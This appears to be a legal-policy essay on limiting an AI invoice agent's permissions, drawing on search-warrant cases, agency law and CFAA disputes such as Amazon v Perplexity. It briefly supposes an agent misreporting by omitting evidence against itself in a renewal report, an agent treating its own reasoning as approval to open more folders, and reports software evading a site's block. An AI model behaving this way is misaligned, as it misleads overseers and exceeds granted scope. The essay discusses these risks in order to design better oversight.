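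The closest comparison is with the reviews that US states introduced for government agencies. The first law requiring them dates from 1976, and half the states eventually passed one. Gersen writes that these laws soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the early reviews probably did some good by removing the least useful agencies, but that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive and the process became routine. The institute has a reason to criticise the older design, since it recommends reviewing individual regulations as well, but its account fits Gersen's.

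In a company's first access review, managers may remove the accounts of people who left years ago, and later reviews may find less each time. Managers can also tire of the task, as people do with approval prompts, and someone who confirms 100 permissions in ten minutes spends an average of six seconds on each.

Microsoft's access review software lets a company choose whether a permission continues or ends if the reviewer doesn't answer. If it continues, ignoring the review has the same effect as approving everything in it.

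A company can check whether its reviews work by comparing them with usage logs. If the logs show that 30 of the 100 permissions a manager reviews have gone unused for the past year, and the manager removes only three of those, the review has left in place 90% of the permissions that appear unnecessary. Some of the remaining 27 may have a rare but legitimate use, so the manager should have to give a reason for keeping each one. Limiting the review to unused permissions and any that have changed would also make the list much shorter.

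### A renewal form for the invoice agent

The firm can put these lessons into a short form that the agent's owner completes every 30 days. Software fills in the figures from the records of the payment gateway, the bank and the mail service. The agent shouldn't supply them, because a manipulated agent could leave out the evidence against it.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Use since the last grant | The agent read 40 invoices and made 38 payments, totalling $26,300. The largest was $1,790. |
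| Work outside the limits | An employee paid two invoices above $2,000. |
| Incidents | The gateway refused one payment because the account number didn't match the firm's records. An employee confirmed that the email was fraudulent. |
| Changes | The supplier lookup tool has a new version, which an employee has checked. |
| Unused scope to remove | Three approved suppliers have received no payments in 13 months. |
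| Owner | The accounts payable manager, with a named deputy |
| Decision | Renew without the three suppliers |
| New end date | 30 days from the decision, or the last working day before that |
| If nobody answers | The permission lapses |

The 13-month period keeps the firm from removing a supplier that sends one bill a year. The owner must be a particular person, since a reminder to a whole department is easy to ignore. If that person leaves the firm, the deputy takes over until the next end date.

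The owner can renew the permission as it is, renew it with a narrower scope or let it lapse. A wider scope needs a new grant, with the same checks as the first one. The owner should decide based on current evidence, as a judge does when police ask to replace an expired warrant. In the example, the gateway stopped the payment, so the fraudulent email isn't a reason to end the permission. If the bank had accepted the payment, the owner should let the permission lapse until someone has found out why.

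The form allows one extension of up to seven days, for instance if the owner is waiting for the result of an investigation. Without that limit, the firm could grant one short extension after another, as Congress did in April 2026, and never complete a review.

The software sends reminders to the owner and deputy a week before the end date and again the day before. If neither answers, the issuer stops creating tokens for the agent, and existing tokens expire by the end date. An employee then pays the waiting invoices by hand until somebody completes the form.

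## How courts treat broad powers to search

In the 18th century, British customs officers held a standing permission to search called a writ of assistance. It let them enter any house, shop or warehouse by day, with a constable, and break open doors and chests to look for smuggled goods. A writ named no suspect or address, and officers didn't have to tell a court what they had searched. It had no fixed end date, but it lapsed six months after the reigning king or queen died.

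George II died on October 25, 1760, and the news reached Boston in late December. His death meant that the existing writs would lapse the following April, so customs officials asked the highest court in Massachusetts for new ones, and 63 merchants objected. In February 1761 their lawyer, James Otis, argued that a court could issue only a "special" writ, which named a place and relied on a sworn suspicion that smuggled goods were there. Otis also complained that the writs lasted indefinitely and left officers answerable to nobody. Chief Justice Thomas Hutchinson delayed the decision to find out what the practice was in England. Officials there routinely used the kind of writ Otis opposed, and in November the court sided with the customs officers.

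The lapse gave critics a hearing, much as a sunset clause does, but it didn't change the outcome. It was also a poor way to limit a search power, because a king's death has nothing to do with whether an officer still needs to search. George II had reigned for 33 years, so an officer could have held a writ for decades without having to justify it again.

### General warrants and particularity

English courts soon became stricter. In 1763 Lord Halifax, a government minister, ordered the arrest of whoever had written, printed and published issue 45 of *The North Briton*, which had attacked the king's speech to Parliament. The warrant named nobody. The king's messengers arrested 49 people and searched the home of John Wilkes, the member of Parliament behind the paper. Wilkes sued Robert Wood, an official who had taken part in the search. In *Wilkes v Wood*, Chief Justice Charles Pratt told the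 jury that letting messengers search wherever their suspicions fell would destroy people's liberty, and the jury awarded Wilkes £1,000.

The warrant in *Entick v Carrington* (1765) named its target, the writer John Entick, but covered all his books and papers. Four messengers searched his house for four hours. The government argued that ministers had issued such warrants for decades and needed them. Pratt, by then Lord Camden, replied that neither long practice nor usefulness could make a search lawful, and that no statute or earlier case gave ministers this power.

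The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, responded to these abuses. Under its text, quoted in full in Bomboy's *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (2026), a judge may issue a warrant only if there is "probable cause", meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The warrant must also "particularly" describe the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized, a requirement known as particularity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Geofence Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a warrant that names only an offence and lets officers choose whom to arrest and where to search is a general warrant and is plainly unconstitutional.

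The invoice agent's original mailbox permission resembles Entick's warrant. It identifies whose papers the agent may search but covers all of them.

### Limits on time

A search that continues for weeks can become general even if it starts with a specific target. In the 1960s a New York law let judges authorise eavesdropping for up to two months at a time. Investigators looking into bribes for liquor licences used it to bug two offices, and the recordings helped convict Ralph Berger. In *Berger v New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck the law down. It reasoned that two months of listening amounted to a series of searches based on a single showing of probable cause, and that the bugs would record everyone who came in, including people unconnected to the crime. Judges could also extend an order without fresh evidence, and investigators didn't have to stop once they had heard what they were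 looking for.

An earlier case, *Sgro v United States* (1932), dealt with renewal. On July 6, 1926, during Prohibition, a federal official issued a warrant to search for illegal alcohol. It went unused and, by law, expired after ten days. On July 27 the official changed the date and issued it again with no new evidence. The Supreme Court held that the second warrant was invalid, because each warrant needs facts that justify a search at the time of issue. A token issuer makes the same mistake if it replaces an agent's expired token without checking whether the agent still has work to do.

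Federal law now sets these limits:

| Power | Time limit | Continuing after that |
|---|---|---|
| Search of a place | 14 days to carry out the search | A new warrant |
| Tracking device | 10 days to install it, then up to 45 days of use | Extensions of up to 45 days, for good cause |
| Wiretap | 30 days, or less if investigators achieve their aim sooner | A new application with the same proof as the first |
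| Computers and stored data | 14 days to seize or copy them | No fixed limit on examining the copy |

Congress wrote the wiretap rule in 1968 in response to *Berger*. The rule limits a wiretap by both a date and an event, much as the firm ends a payment permission on confirmation or after ten minutes.

The last row leaves a gap, because police who copy a hard drive on day 14 can still be reading it months later, although they may look only for what the warrant describes. Similarly, an agent that copies 10,000 messages from a mailbox into its own storage during a five-minute run still has the copies after its mail permission ends.

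### Geofence warrants

Police use a geofence warrant when they know where and when a crime happened but have no suspect. The warrant orders a company to identify the phones that were nearby. Google received its first in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Most were for data from Location History, an optional service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes.

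In *United States v. Smith*, the Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, considered a warrant from an investigation into the robbery of a postal worker in Mississippi. The warrant covered one hour and an area of about 98,000 square metres around a post office. To find phones that had been in the area during that hour, Google had to search all 592 million accounts with Location History, and the search identified three devices. The court ruled that the breadth of this search made the warrant a general warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judges accepted that the results might be narrow but held that the search was not, because investigators had gone through hundreds of millions of people's records without describing a suspect.

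The investigators also interpreted the warrant's limits loosely. The warrant said they would use "further legal process" to get more information about the devices. They took this to mean asking Google, so they decided for themselves that all three devices were relevant and got the owners' details without going back to a judge. Google had already returned data for an area almost four times as large as the warrant allowed. An agent told to "get approval" before opening another folder could similarly decide that its own reasoning was enough, and a mail service could return more than the agent's permission covers, so written limits need checks to enforce them.

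Other courts and scholars disagree with *Smith*. The law professor Orin Kerr called the ruling astonishing in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants* (2024). He later argued to the Supreme Court, in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), that a geofence warrant can be particular enough if its limits on time and space are narrow. Georgia's Supreme Court upheld two such warrants in 2025. The same year, four of the eight participating judges on Texas's highest criminal court found another warrant particular enough.

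The disagreement is largely about how many records the police have searched when software examines 592 million to find three. One side says 592 million, and the other says three. On the first view, almost any search of a large database without a named suspect is a general search, however little it returns. One federal court applied *Smith* this broadly in *United States v. Sealed*, refusing warrants for lists of phones that had connected to cell towers near nine crime scenes, even though each request covered an hour or less.

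### *Chatrie v. United States*

The Supreme Court first ruled on geofence warrants in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on June 29. A robber had taken $195,000 from a Virginia credit union, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a three-step geofence warrant that led them to Okello Chatrie.

| Step | What the police could obtain | Who chose the phones | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One hour of locations within 150 metres, without names | The warrant covered every phone in the area | 19 |
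| 2 | Two hours of locations anywhere, without names | The police | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | The police | 3 |

By six votes to three, the Court held that obtaining this data was a search, so the Fourth Amendment applied. The government had argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan replied in the majority opinion that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She added that a short time window does little to limit the government's power when officials can choose any two hours from a complete record of someone's movements. Police could also easily get around a time limit on warrantless access. If they could take six hours of data without a warrant, they might take 6 a.m. to noon and then ask for 12:30 to 6:30.

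The same reasoning applies to agents. If a token opens a mailbox with ten years of messages, the agent can search any of them, even if the token lasts only five minutes. The firm needs to limit the date range the agent can search as well as how long the token lasts.

The Court left the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that had heard the case before, to decide whether the warrant was particular enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. Under the warrant, police would only "attempt" to narrow the list, with no criteria for doing so and no further approval from a judge. The police at first asked for more data on all 19 phones and reduced the number only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list exposed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

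A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad (Quinlan, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*, 2026). The court set a date for argument in October (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026), and the question was still open in November. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (NC Criminal Law, 2026) notes that nobody will know whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all until the courts settle the question.

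A ruling against the warrant may not help Chatrie. Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors can use evidence from a defective warrant if the police reasonably relied on it. The Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions in *Smith* for this reason, and NC Criminal Law expects the same result for Chatrie. Google has done more to stop these searches than either ruling by storing Location History on users' own devices, a change it began in July 2025. It says it can no longer answer geofence requests for that data.

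### Hacking warrants in England

England's High Court returned to *Wilkes* and *Entick* in January 2021, in a case about government hacking brought by the campaign group Privacy International. A 1994 law lets a minister authorise the intelligence services to interfere with property "specified" in a warrant, including computers. A specialist tribunal had decided in 2016 that a warrant could specify a whole class of property. The High Court disagreed and held that a warrant must be specific enough for someone to tell from its wording which property it covers, without relying on an officer's judgement about who deserves suspicion.

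The court relied on a rule of interpretation that judges won't assume Parliament meant general words to override a basic right. Parliament can still override one if it does so clearly. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, for example, expressly provides for bulk hacking warrants aimed mainly at people overseas, so the ruling didn't end broad hacking powers.

A judge may read a vague power narrowly to protect the people it affects, but a mail server that receives a token for "full access" gives full access. The firm can't count on anyone to narrow the permission later, so it has to write the limits itself.

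### When software does the searching

The Fourth Amendment applies directly when police use software to search, and also when they make a company do it for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* for different reasons, wrote that the government had searched Chatrie's data as soon as it compelled Google to look through it. On that reasoning, police couldn't avoid the Amendment by ordering a firm to have its AI agent search the files.

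A current dispute concerns Flock, a company whose AI-powered cameras record passing vehicles. KSAT's *Texas man seeks to have armed robbery conviction tossed* (2026) reports that Texas has about 13,000 of these cameras and police need no warrant to search the records. Officers used the records to trace the movements of Charles Brownlee, who is serving 60 years for five armed robberies. Brownlee's lawyers told the Fifth Circuit on October 5 that police had found a car in the data without first knowing which car they wanted. The Justice Department replied that the cameras record only scattered glimpses of what anyone can see from the road, according to FOX 4's *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*.

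In March the Fifth Circuit upheld a stop that followed an alert from a single camera in the system, because one camera can't reconstruct a person's movements. But on October 1 a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, held that police had violated the Fourth Amendment by using Flock data in a drug case, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Are Flock searches constitutional?*. The cases involve different facts, but they suggest that whether a search is constitutional may depend more on how much data the software can combine than on whether any one photograph is private.

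Courts also disagree about other searches that start without a suspect. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Colorado decision held that police needed a warrant to find out who had searched for particular words online, but a 2025 Pennsylvania decision held that they didn't. The firm expects *Chatrie* to prompt similar challenges to facial recognition and to requests for emails and documents stored online.

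Judges have more experience with simpler software, such as the programs email companies use to compare attachments with fingerprints of known child abuse images and report any matches. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four attachments that no employee had opened, and an officer looked at them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a search, because the officer learned more from the images than the match had revealed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had allowed officers to open files after similar matches.

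Kerr proposed in a 2005 article, *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World*, that a search of data happens when the data, or information about it, is exposed to a person. On this view, a program that checks a million files and displays one has searched only one. The rule works well for a program that can only report a match, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which can read the same files and then answer any question about them. The police might have looked at only one answer, but they could get the rest by asking. The majority in *Chatrie* was worried about that kind of reach, although it didn't discuss language models.

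Security Boulevard's *Mass Data, Mass Surveillance and the Erosion of Particularity* (2026) makes a related criticism of geofence warrants. The government takes everything inside a boundary and then decides what matters, often with the help of algorithms, even though the particularity requirement was supposed to limit what it could take.

If the mail service finds the invoices and passes on only those, the invoice agent never receives the other messages. But if the model has to find the invoices itself, it reads the whole mailbox, even if its report to the firm mentions only 40 messages.

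### Consent from a private grantor

None of these rules prevents the firm from giving its agent access to the whole mailbox. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and those acting for it, and even the police don't need a warrant if the owner consents to a search. A firm that connects an agent to its mail has consented to a search, so the closest comparison is how courts decide what an owner's consent covers.

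The leading case is *Florida v Jimeno* (1991). An officer stopped Enio Jimeno's car for a traffic offence, told him he suspected it contained drugs and asked to search it. Jimeno agreed, and the officer found cocaine in a folded paper bag on the floor. The Supreme Court asked what a typical reasonable person would have understood the permission to cover. It held that the permission covered the bag, because the officer had said he was looking for drugs and people usually carry drugs in some kind of container. But the Court thought it was probably unreasonable to treat permission to search a car's trunk as permission to break open a locked briefcase inside it.

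Under this test, the purpose of a search helps set its scope. If an employee asks the agent to find Harrow Paper's latest invoice, opening an attachment from Harrow Paper is like opening the paper bag. Reading the personnel folder is outside the request, even if the agent's token gives it access. Nobody can tell this limit from the token unless somebody has recorded the purpose with the permission.

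Under *Jimeno*, it is also up to the owner to limit the search, and the majority noted that Jimeno had not done so. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that agreeing to a search of a car doesn't mean agreeing to a search of every closed container in it, and that police who want to open one can ask. For agents, Marshall's rule is the safer default, because asking takes little effort and someone connecting a mailbox is unlikely to think of every folder they would rather keep private.

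The majority in *Chatrie* was more sceptical about what people agree to when they click. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn on Location History and warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Google didn't state in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. The Court refused to treat turning on Location History as a free choice to share everything with the police. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, thought Chatrie had disclosed the data voluntarily. The ruling concerns what the government may obtain and doesn't cancel a user's agreement with a company. However, a grantor who clicks "Allow All" may have understood just as little about what they were agreeing to.

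Consent can also outlast its purpose. In *State v. Burch*, Wisconsin police were investigating a vehicle incident when George Burch agreed to let them search his phone. They kept a copy of its contents, which officers from another agency searched two months later in a murder investigation. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence, reasoning that excluding it would not deter any misconduct, and did not decide whether the search was lawful. In the terms used for AI agents, the copy gave the police residual authority that Burch probably never thought about.

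The comparison with consent has a weakness, because the person who agrees may not be the person whose privacy is at stake. The firm's mailbox contains an employee's message about an illness and a supplier's confidential prices, and neither the employee nor the supplier chose to show them to an agent. A warrant protects such people by requiring a judge to consider the limits in advance. No judge reviews a private grant, so whoever writes it has to consider the limits.

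The firm could write the mailbox permission like this: "To find and record supplier invoices, the agent may read messages in the invoice folder that arrived in the past 60 days. This permission ends 30 days after it is issued. The agent must delete its copy of each message once the invoice is paid or refused. It may not search any other folder unless the accounts payable manager approves that folder by name." The mail service or a gateway should enforce the folder restriction, the date range and the expiry. The stated purpose is harder to enforce automatically, but the manager can compare it with the search logs when the permission comes up for renewal.

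## How courts treat broad authority given to agents and software

No judge reviews a private grant of authority before it takes effect, but a court may have to interpret it later if somebody disputes what the holder did. Courts have long done this with powers of attorney, documents in which one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act for them. In this branch of law an agent is a person or a company, so it is debatable how far the rules apply to software. They do, however, deal with the same problem of wide authority that outlasts the reason for it.

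### Powers of attorney

Courts usually read powers of attorney strictly. The standard authority is *Bryant, Powis and Bryant v La Banque du Peuple* (1893), which the Privy Council in London heard on appeal from Quebec. A company's agent had used a broad power of attorney to borrow money from a bank. The judges held that a disputed power must appear within the "four corners" of the document, either in express words or by necessary implication. They found no power to borrow, so the company didn't have to repay the loan.

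Under the same judgment, strict reading doesn't protect the principal when the words of the document clearly cover an act. The principal has to honour the act even if the agent abused the power, because outsiders who deal in good faith needn't investigate the agent's motives. The principal can avoid this only by granting less authority in the first place.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that more than half the US states have adopted, lists powers that general wording never gives an agent. Even if a document lets the agent do everything the principal could do, the agent can't make gifts, change who receives an insurance payout or delegate authority to somebody else unless the document expressly grants each of these powers. An agent could use any of them to give away the principal's property or give a stranger control of it. A payment service could copy this idea by making a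 "full access" key exclude new payees and delegation until the firm turns each on.

The Act is less strict about duration. Unless the document sets an end date, the agent's authority continues however long ago the principal signed it. English law is stricter with trustees, who look after property for other people. Under section 25 of the Trustee Act 1925, a trustee can delegate by power of attorney for at most 12 months. The trustee must tell the other trustees in writing, within seven days, who holds the power, when it starts, how long it lasts and why the trustee gave it. The trustee remains liable for everything the holder does. The section doesn't prevent the trustee from granting a new power after the 12 months, so a trustee who wants to keep delegating has to decide again at least once a year.

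### Dealing with an agent after its authority has ended

Sections 3.06 to 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US law by the American Law Institute, set out how an agent's authority ends. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This authority can end by agreement, on a death, or once the agent has notice that the principal has revoked it. It also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If a shop burns down, its manager can't go on ordering stock just because nobody has cancelled the instruction. An access token keeps working through such changes until it expires or somebody revokes it.

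Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes the agent may act for the principal, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. It ends only when that belief stops being reasonable, usually because the outsider has received notice that the agent's authority has ended. The principal can therefore owe money on a deal the agent had no right to make.

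Suppose the firm later lets its invoice agent reorder office supplies, and tells Harrow Paper in writing that the agent may place orders of up to $2,000. At 10:04 a.m. one day, the firm withdraws all the agent's permissions but forgets to disable its login to Harrow's ordering site. At 11:00 a.m. the agent orders $1,240 of paper, and Harrow delivers it. The table shows how the rules for a human agent would apply to this order and some variations.

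| What happened before Harrow accepted the order | Must the firm pay? |
|---|---|
| Harrow had the firm's letter and heard nothing more | Yes, because the letter still made the agent's authority look real |
| The firm emailed Harrow at 10:30 to say the agent could no longer order | No, because Harrow had notice |
| Harrow had the letter, but the order was for $12,400 | No, because Harrow knew about the $2,000 limit |
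| The firm sent no letter but had paid for the agent's orders all year | Yes, because the firm's conduct created the belief |
| The only evidence was the agent's own claim that it could order | No, because the belief didn't come from the firm |

Revoking the agent's tokens would not change any of these answers. The firm's withdrawal procedure therefore also needs to include telling every supplier that has been dealing with the agent. The firm could demand its $1,240 back from a human agent who had known about the withdrawal, but it can't recover anything from a program.

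### Permission to enter someone else's computer

An agent that logs in to a supplier's site is using the supplier's computer, so the firm's permission may not be enough. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access, but it doesn't specify whose authorisation counts. Victims can also sue. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a website suing over stolen information must show intentional access, a lack of authorisation and at least $5,000 in damage.

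In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department allowed him to use the database, but only for police work. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a system or a particular part of it. The department had restricted the sergeant's purpose, but he still had access to the database. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the Court feared criminalising people who break ordinary computer-use rules. The Court also left open whether a gate has to be a technical barrier or can be a term in a contract. A stated purpose that would limit a person's consent to a search may therefore have no effect under the CFAA.

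*Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016) involved Power, a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Users gave Power permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a letter telling Power to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones to keep going. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that after the letter Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's safe deposit box key and brings a shotgun to the bank. If the bank throws that person out, the friend's permission doesn't entitle them to return.

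After that, websites had a simple way to keep out unwanted software. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that if a service used a login and the site had told it to stop, courts almost always found a violation, however useful the service was.

### *Amazon v Perplexity*

Amazon tried this approach against an AI agent called the Assistant, which is built into Perplexity's Comet web browser and can shop on Amazon for a user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* adds that the Assistant can't log in to an account by itself and needs the user's further approval to buy anything.

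Amazon sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop and tried to block the Assistant. Perplexity got around the block by leaving out the label software normally uses to identify itself to websites, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*. Amazon sued in November 2025. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that weakened its advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

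On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have barred the Assistant from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case continued. Chesney thought the question was close but followed *Power Ventures*. She reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that it made no difference whether its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that she refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's losses. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

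On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion doesn't decide whether Amazon's refusal overrides a customer's permission. It starts with an earlier question, which is who accessed Amazon's computers at all, and answers it in three steps:

1. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon sends each page to the browser on the user's computer, and Perplexity sees only the screenshots.
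2. The Assistant can't be the one that accesses Amazon, because the statute punishes "whoever" does so. The opinion calls the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
3. Perplexity doesn't use that tool to get into Amazon. The user does, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entry to Amazon's servers.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers were in control, because they sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. The court also addressed its own decision in *Power Ventures*, explaining that the earlier judges had assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook, and had spent most of their analysis on authorisation.

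The judges' concern for ordinary users supported the result. If Perplexity had committed a crime, its customers might have been guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to prosecute people for shopping with a new kind of browser. The CFAA is a criminal statute, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in favour of the accused. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason as its federal claim.

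On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

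The case is still going. At a November 20 hearing, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might survive (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since dismissed some of the amended claims but let Amazon pursue those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on evidence about how Comet communicates with Amazon, so Amazon could still win if it proves that some version works differently.

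### What the August ruling left open

The Ninth Circuit did not overrule *Power Ventures*, so if a court finds that an AI company, rather than the user, is accessing a site, the company may still need the site's permission as well as the user's. An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Oracle v Rimini Street* (2018), supports the opposite conclusion. A support company used automated tools, which Oracle's terms prohibited, to download Oracle's files for its customers. The court found no violation of California's computer access law because the customers were allowed to take the files. Wu argues that a ban on a particular agent is also a rule about method, since the user's password still works.

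The ruling may not protect more independent agents either. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The Assistant relies on a user's direction and runs on the user's computer, whereas many agents now run on their developer's servers and contact websites from there. OpenAI said in 2025, for example, that its ChatGPT agent works on its own virtual computer. The judges expressly declined to say whether a company with more control over its agent would be accessing the site itself. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit, although two agents could do the same shopping and differ only in where the software runs.

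The August ruling gives the invoice agent's vendor little protection if the vendor runs the agent in the cloud, because the vendor's computers then contact the supplier's site. The firm can avoid the problem by asking each supplier for permission before the agent logs in.

Contract and tort claims also remain possible. Under the opinion, Amazon can still control access through its terms of service, and McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thinks Perplexity might still be at legal risk. Commenting on the same page, law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. He asks whether that case suggests Amazon should win too, under other laws.

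Customers may also be at risk. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's conditions on agents apply to the users who deploy them, not to companies like Perplexity. It says Amazon suspended some customers' accounts at first, then reversed course. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had terminated any accounts. Techdirt expects public anger would deter Amazon from suing its customers, but warns that a threatening letter can work without a lawsuit.

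Amazon has continued to block agents without a court's help. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the terms its customers have accepted. Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse can't see the passwords. Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites.

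### Kerr's agency test and its critics

The law professor Orin Kerr argues in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that when a site requires a login, access is authorised only if it comes from the account holder or the account holder's agent. Under this test, someone who borrows a password is authorised only while acting for the account holder. Kerr proposed it before AI agents existed in their current form.

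Kerr's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), published in the magazine Reason before the August ruling, repeats the test and its examples. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to an email account and asked her to collect students' assignments from it. Because she was acting for Kerr, she had the same right to access the account. In another case, a man named Rich paid an employee of a LendingTree customer for a password and used it to make money for himself, which put him in the same position as someone who had guessed or stolen it. In a third example, an employee who had a key to his employer's home so that he could feed the pets became a trespasser when he used it for another reason.

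Kerr also doubts that every login counts as a gate. Some passwords protect private messages or police records, but a shop may ask people to create an account mainly so it can calculate delivery costs or target advertisements. It is unclear whether the law should protect such an account in the same way.

Some critics think the test gives account holders too much power. According to Forkast, Amazon argued that authorisation belongs personally to the account holder, who can't delegate it to another company's software. Other critics think account holders should have more power. In *United States v Nosal* (2016), former employees used a current employee's password, with her consent, to take their old firm's data. The majority upheld the convictions. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, he would have accepted permission from either the computer's owner or a legitimate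 account holder. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Sharing Passwords Can Violate Criminal Anti-Hacking Laws* quotes the dissent, which compares the borrower to a houseguest's invited visitor, who isn't a burglar even if the homeowner objects.

Wu adapts Kerr's test to AI agents. Courts would presume that an AI company has the user's authorisation whenever its agent is carrying out the user's task, wherever the software runs. The website could defeat the presumption by showing that the company had used the session for its own purposes. Wu acknowledges that this may be hard to show because the website never sees the user's instructions. However, he notes that the website can examine the requests reaching its servers and demand other evidence in a lawsuit.

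The approaches give different results if the vendor that runs the firm's agent in the cloud logs in to Harrow Paper's site even though Harrow bans all AI agents. In the last column, the firm has agreed to let the vendor copy Harrow's prices for use in the vendor's own product.

| Approach | Vendor downloads the firm's invoice | Vendor copies Harrow's prices for itself |
|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | Unauthorised, because Harrow has refused | Unauthorised, because Harrow has refused |
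| Kerr's test | Authorised, because the vendor is acting for the firm | Unauthorised, because it is acting for itself |
| Reinhardt's dissent | Authorised, because the firm agreed | Authorised, because the firm agreed |
| Wu's presumption | Authorised, unless Harrow shows that the vendor had another purpose | Unauthorised, once Harrow shows the vendor's purpose |

The test that Kerr and Wu share has the advantage of limiting the vendor to the job the firm gave it. Under Reinhardt's test, a careless "allow all" would let the vendor use the site however it likes. *Power Ventures* would let Harrow make a criminal matter of the vendor's access even if the agent only collects the firm's own invoices. Whichever test applies, Harrow could still close the firm's account or sue for breach of its terms.

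### Whether software can be an agent in law

Kerr's assistant and the agents in *Bryant* and the *Restatement* were all people. Wu quotes the *Restatement*'s position that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", since a program can't hold rights or owe duties. The Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant the same way, though only for purposes of the CFAA.

If the invoice agent is a tool, it has no authority of its own, actual or apparent, and its orders are the firm's orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if nobody reviews what it does. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own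 actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

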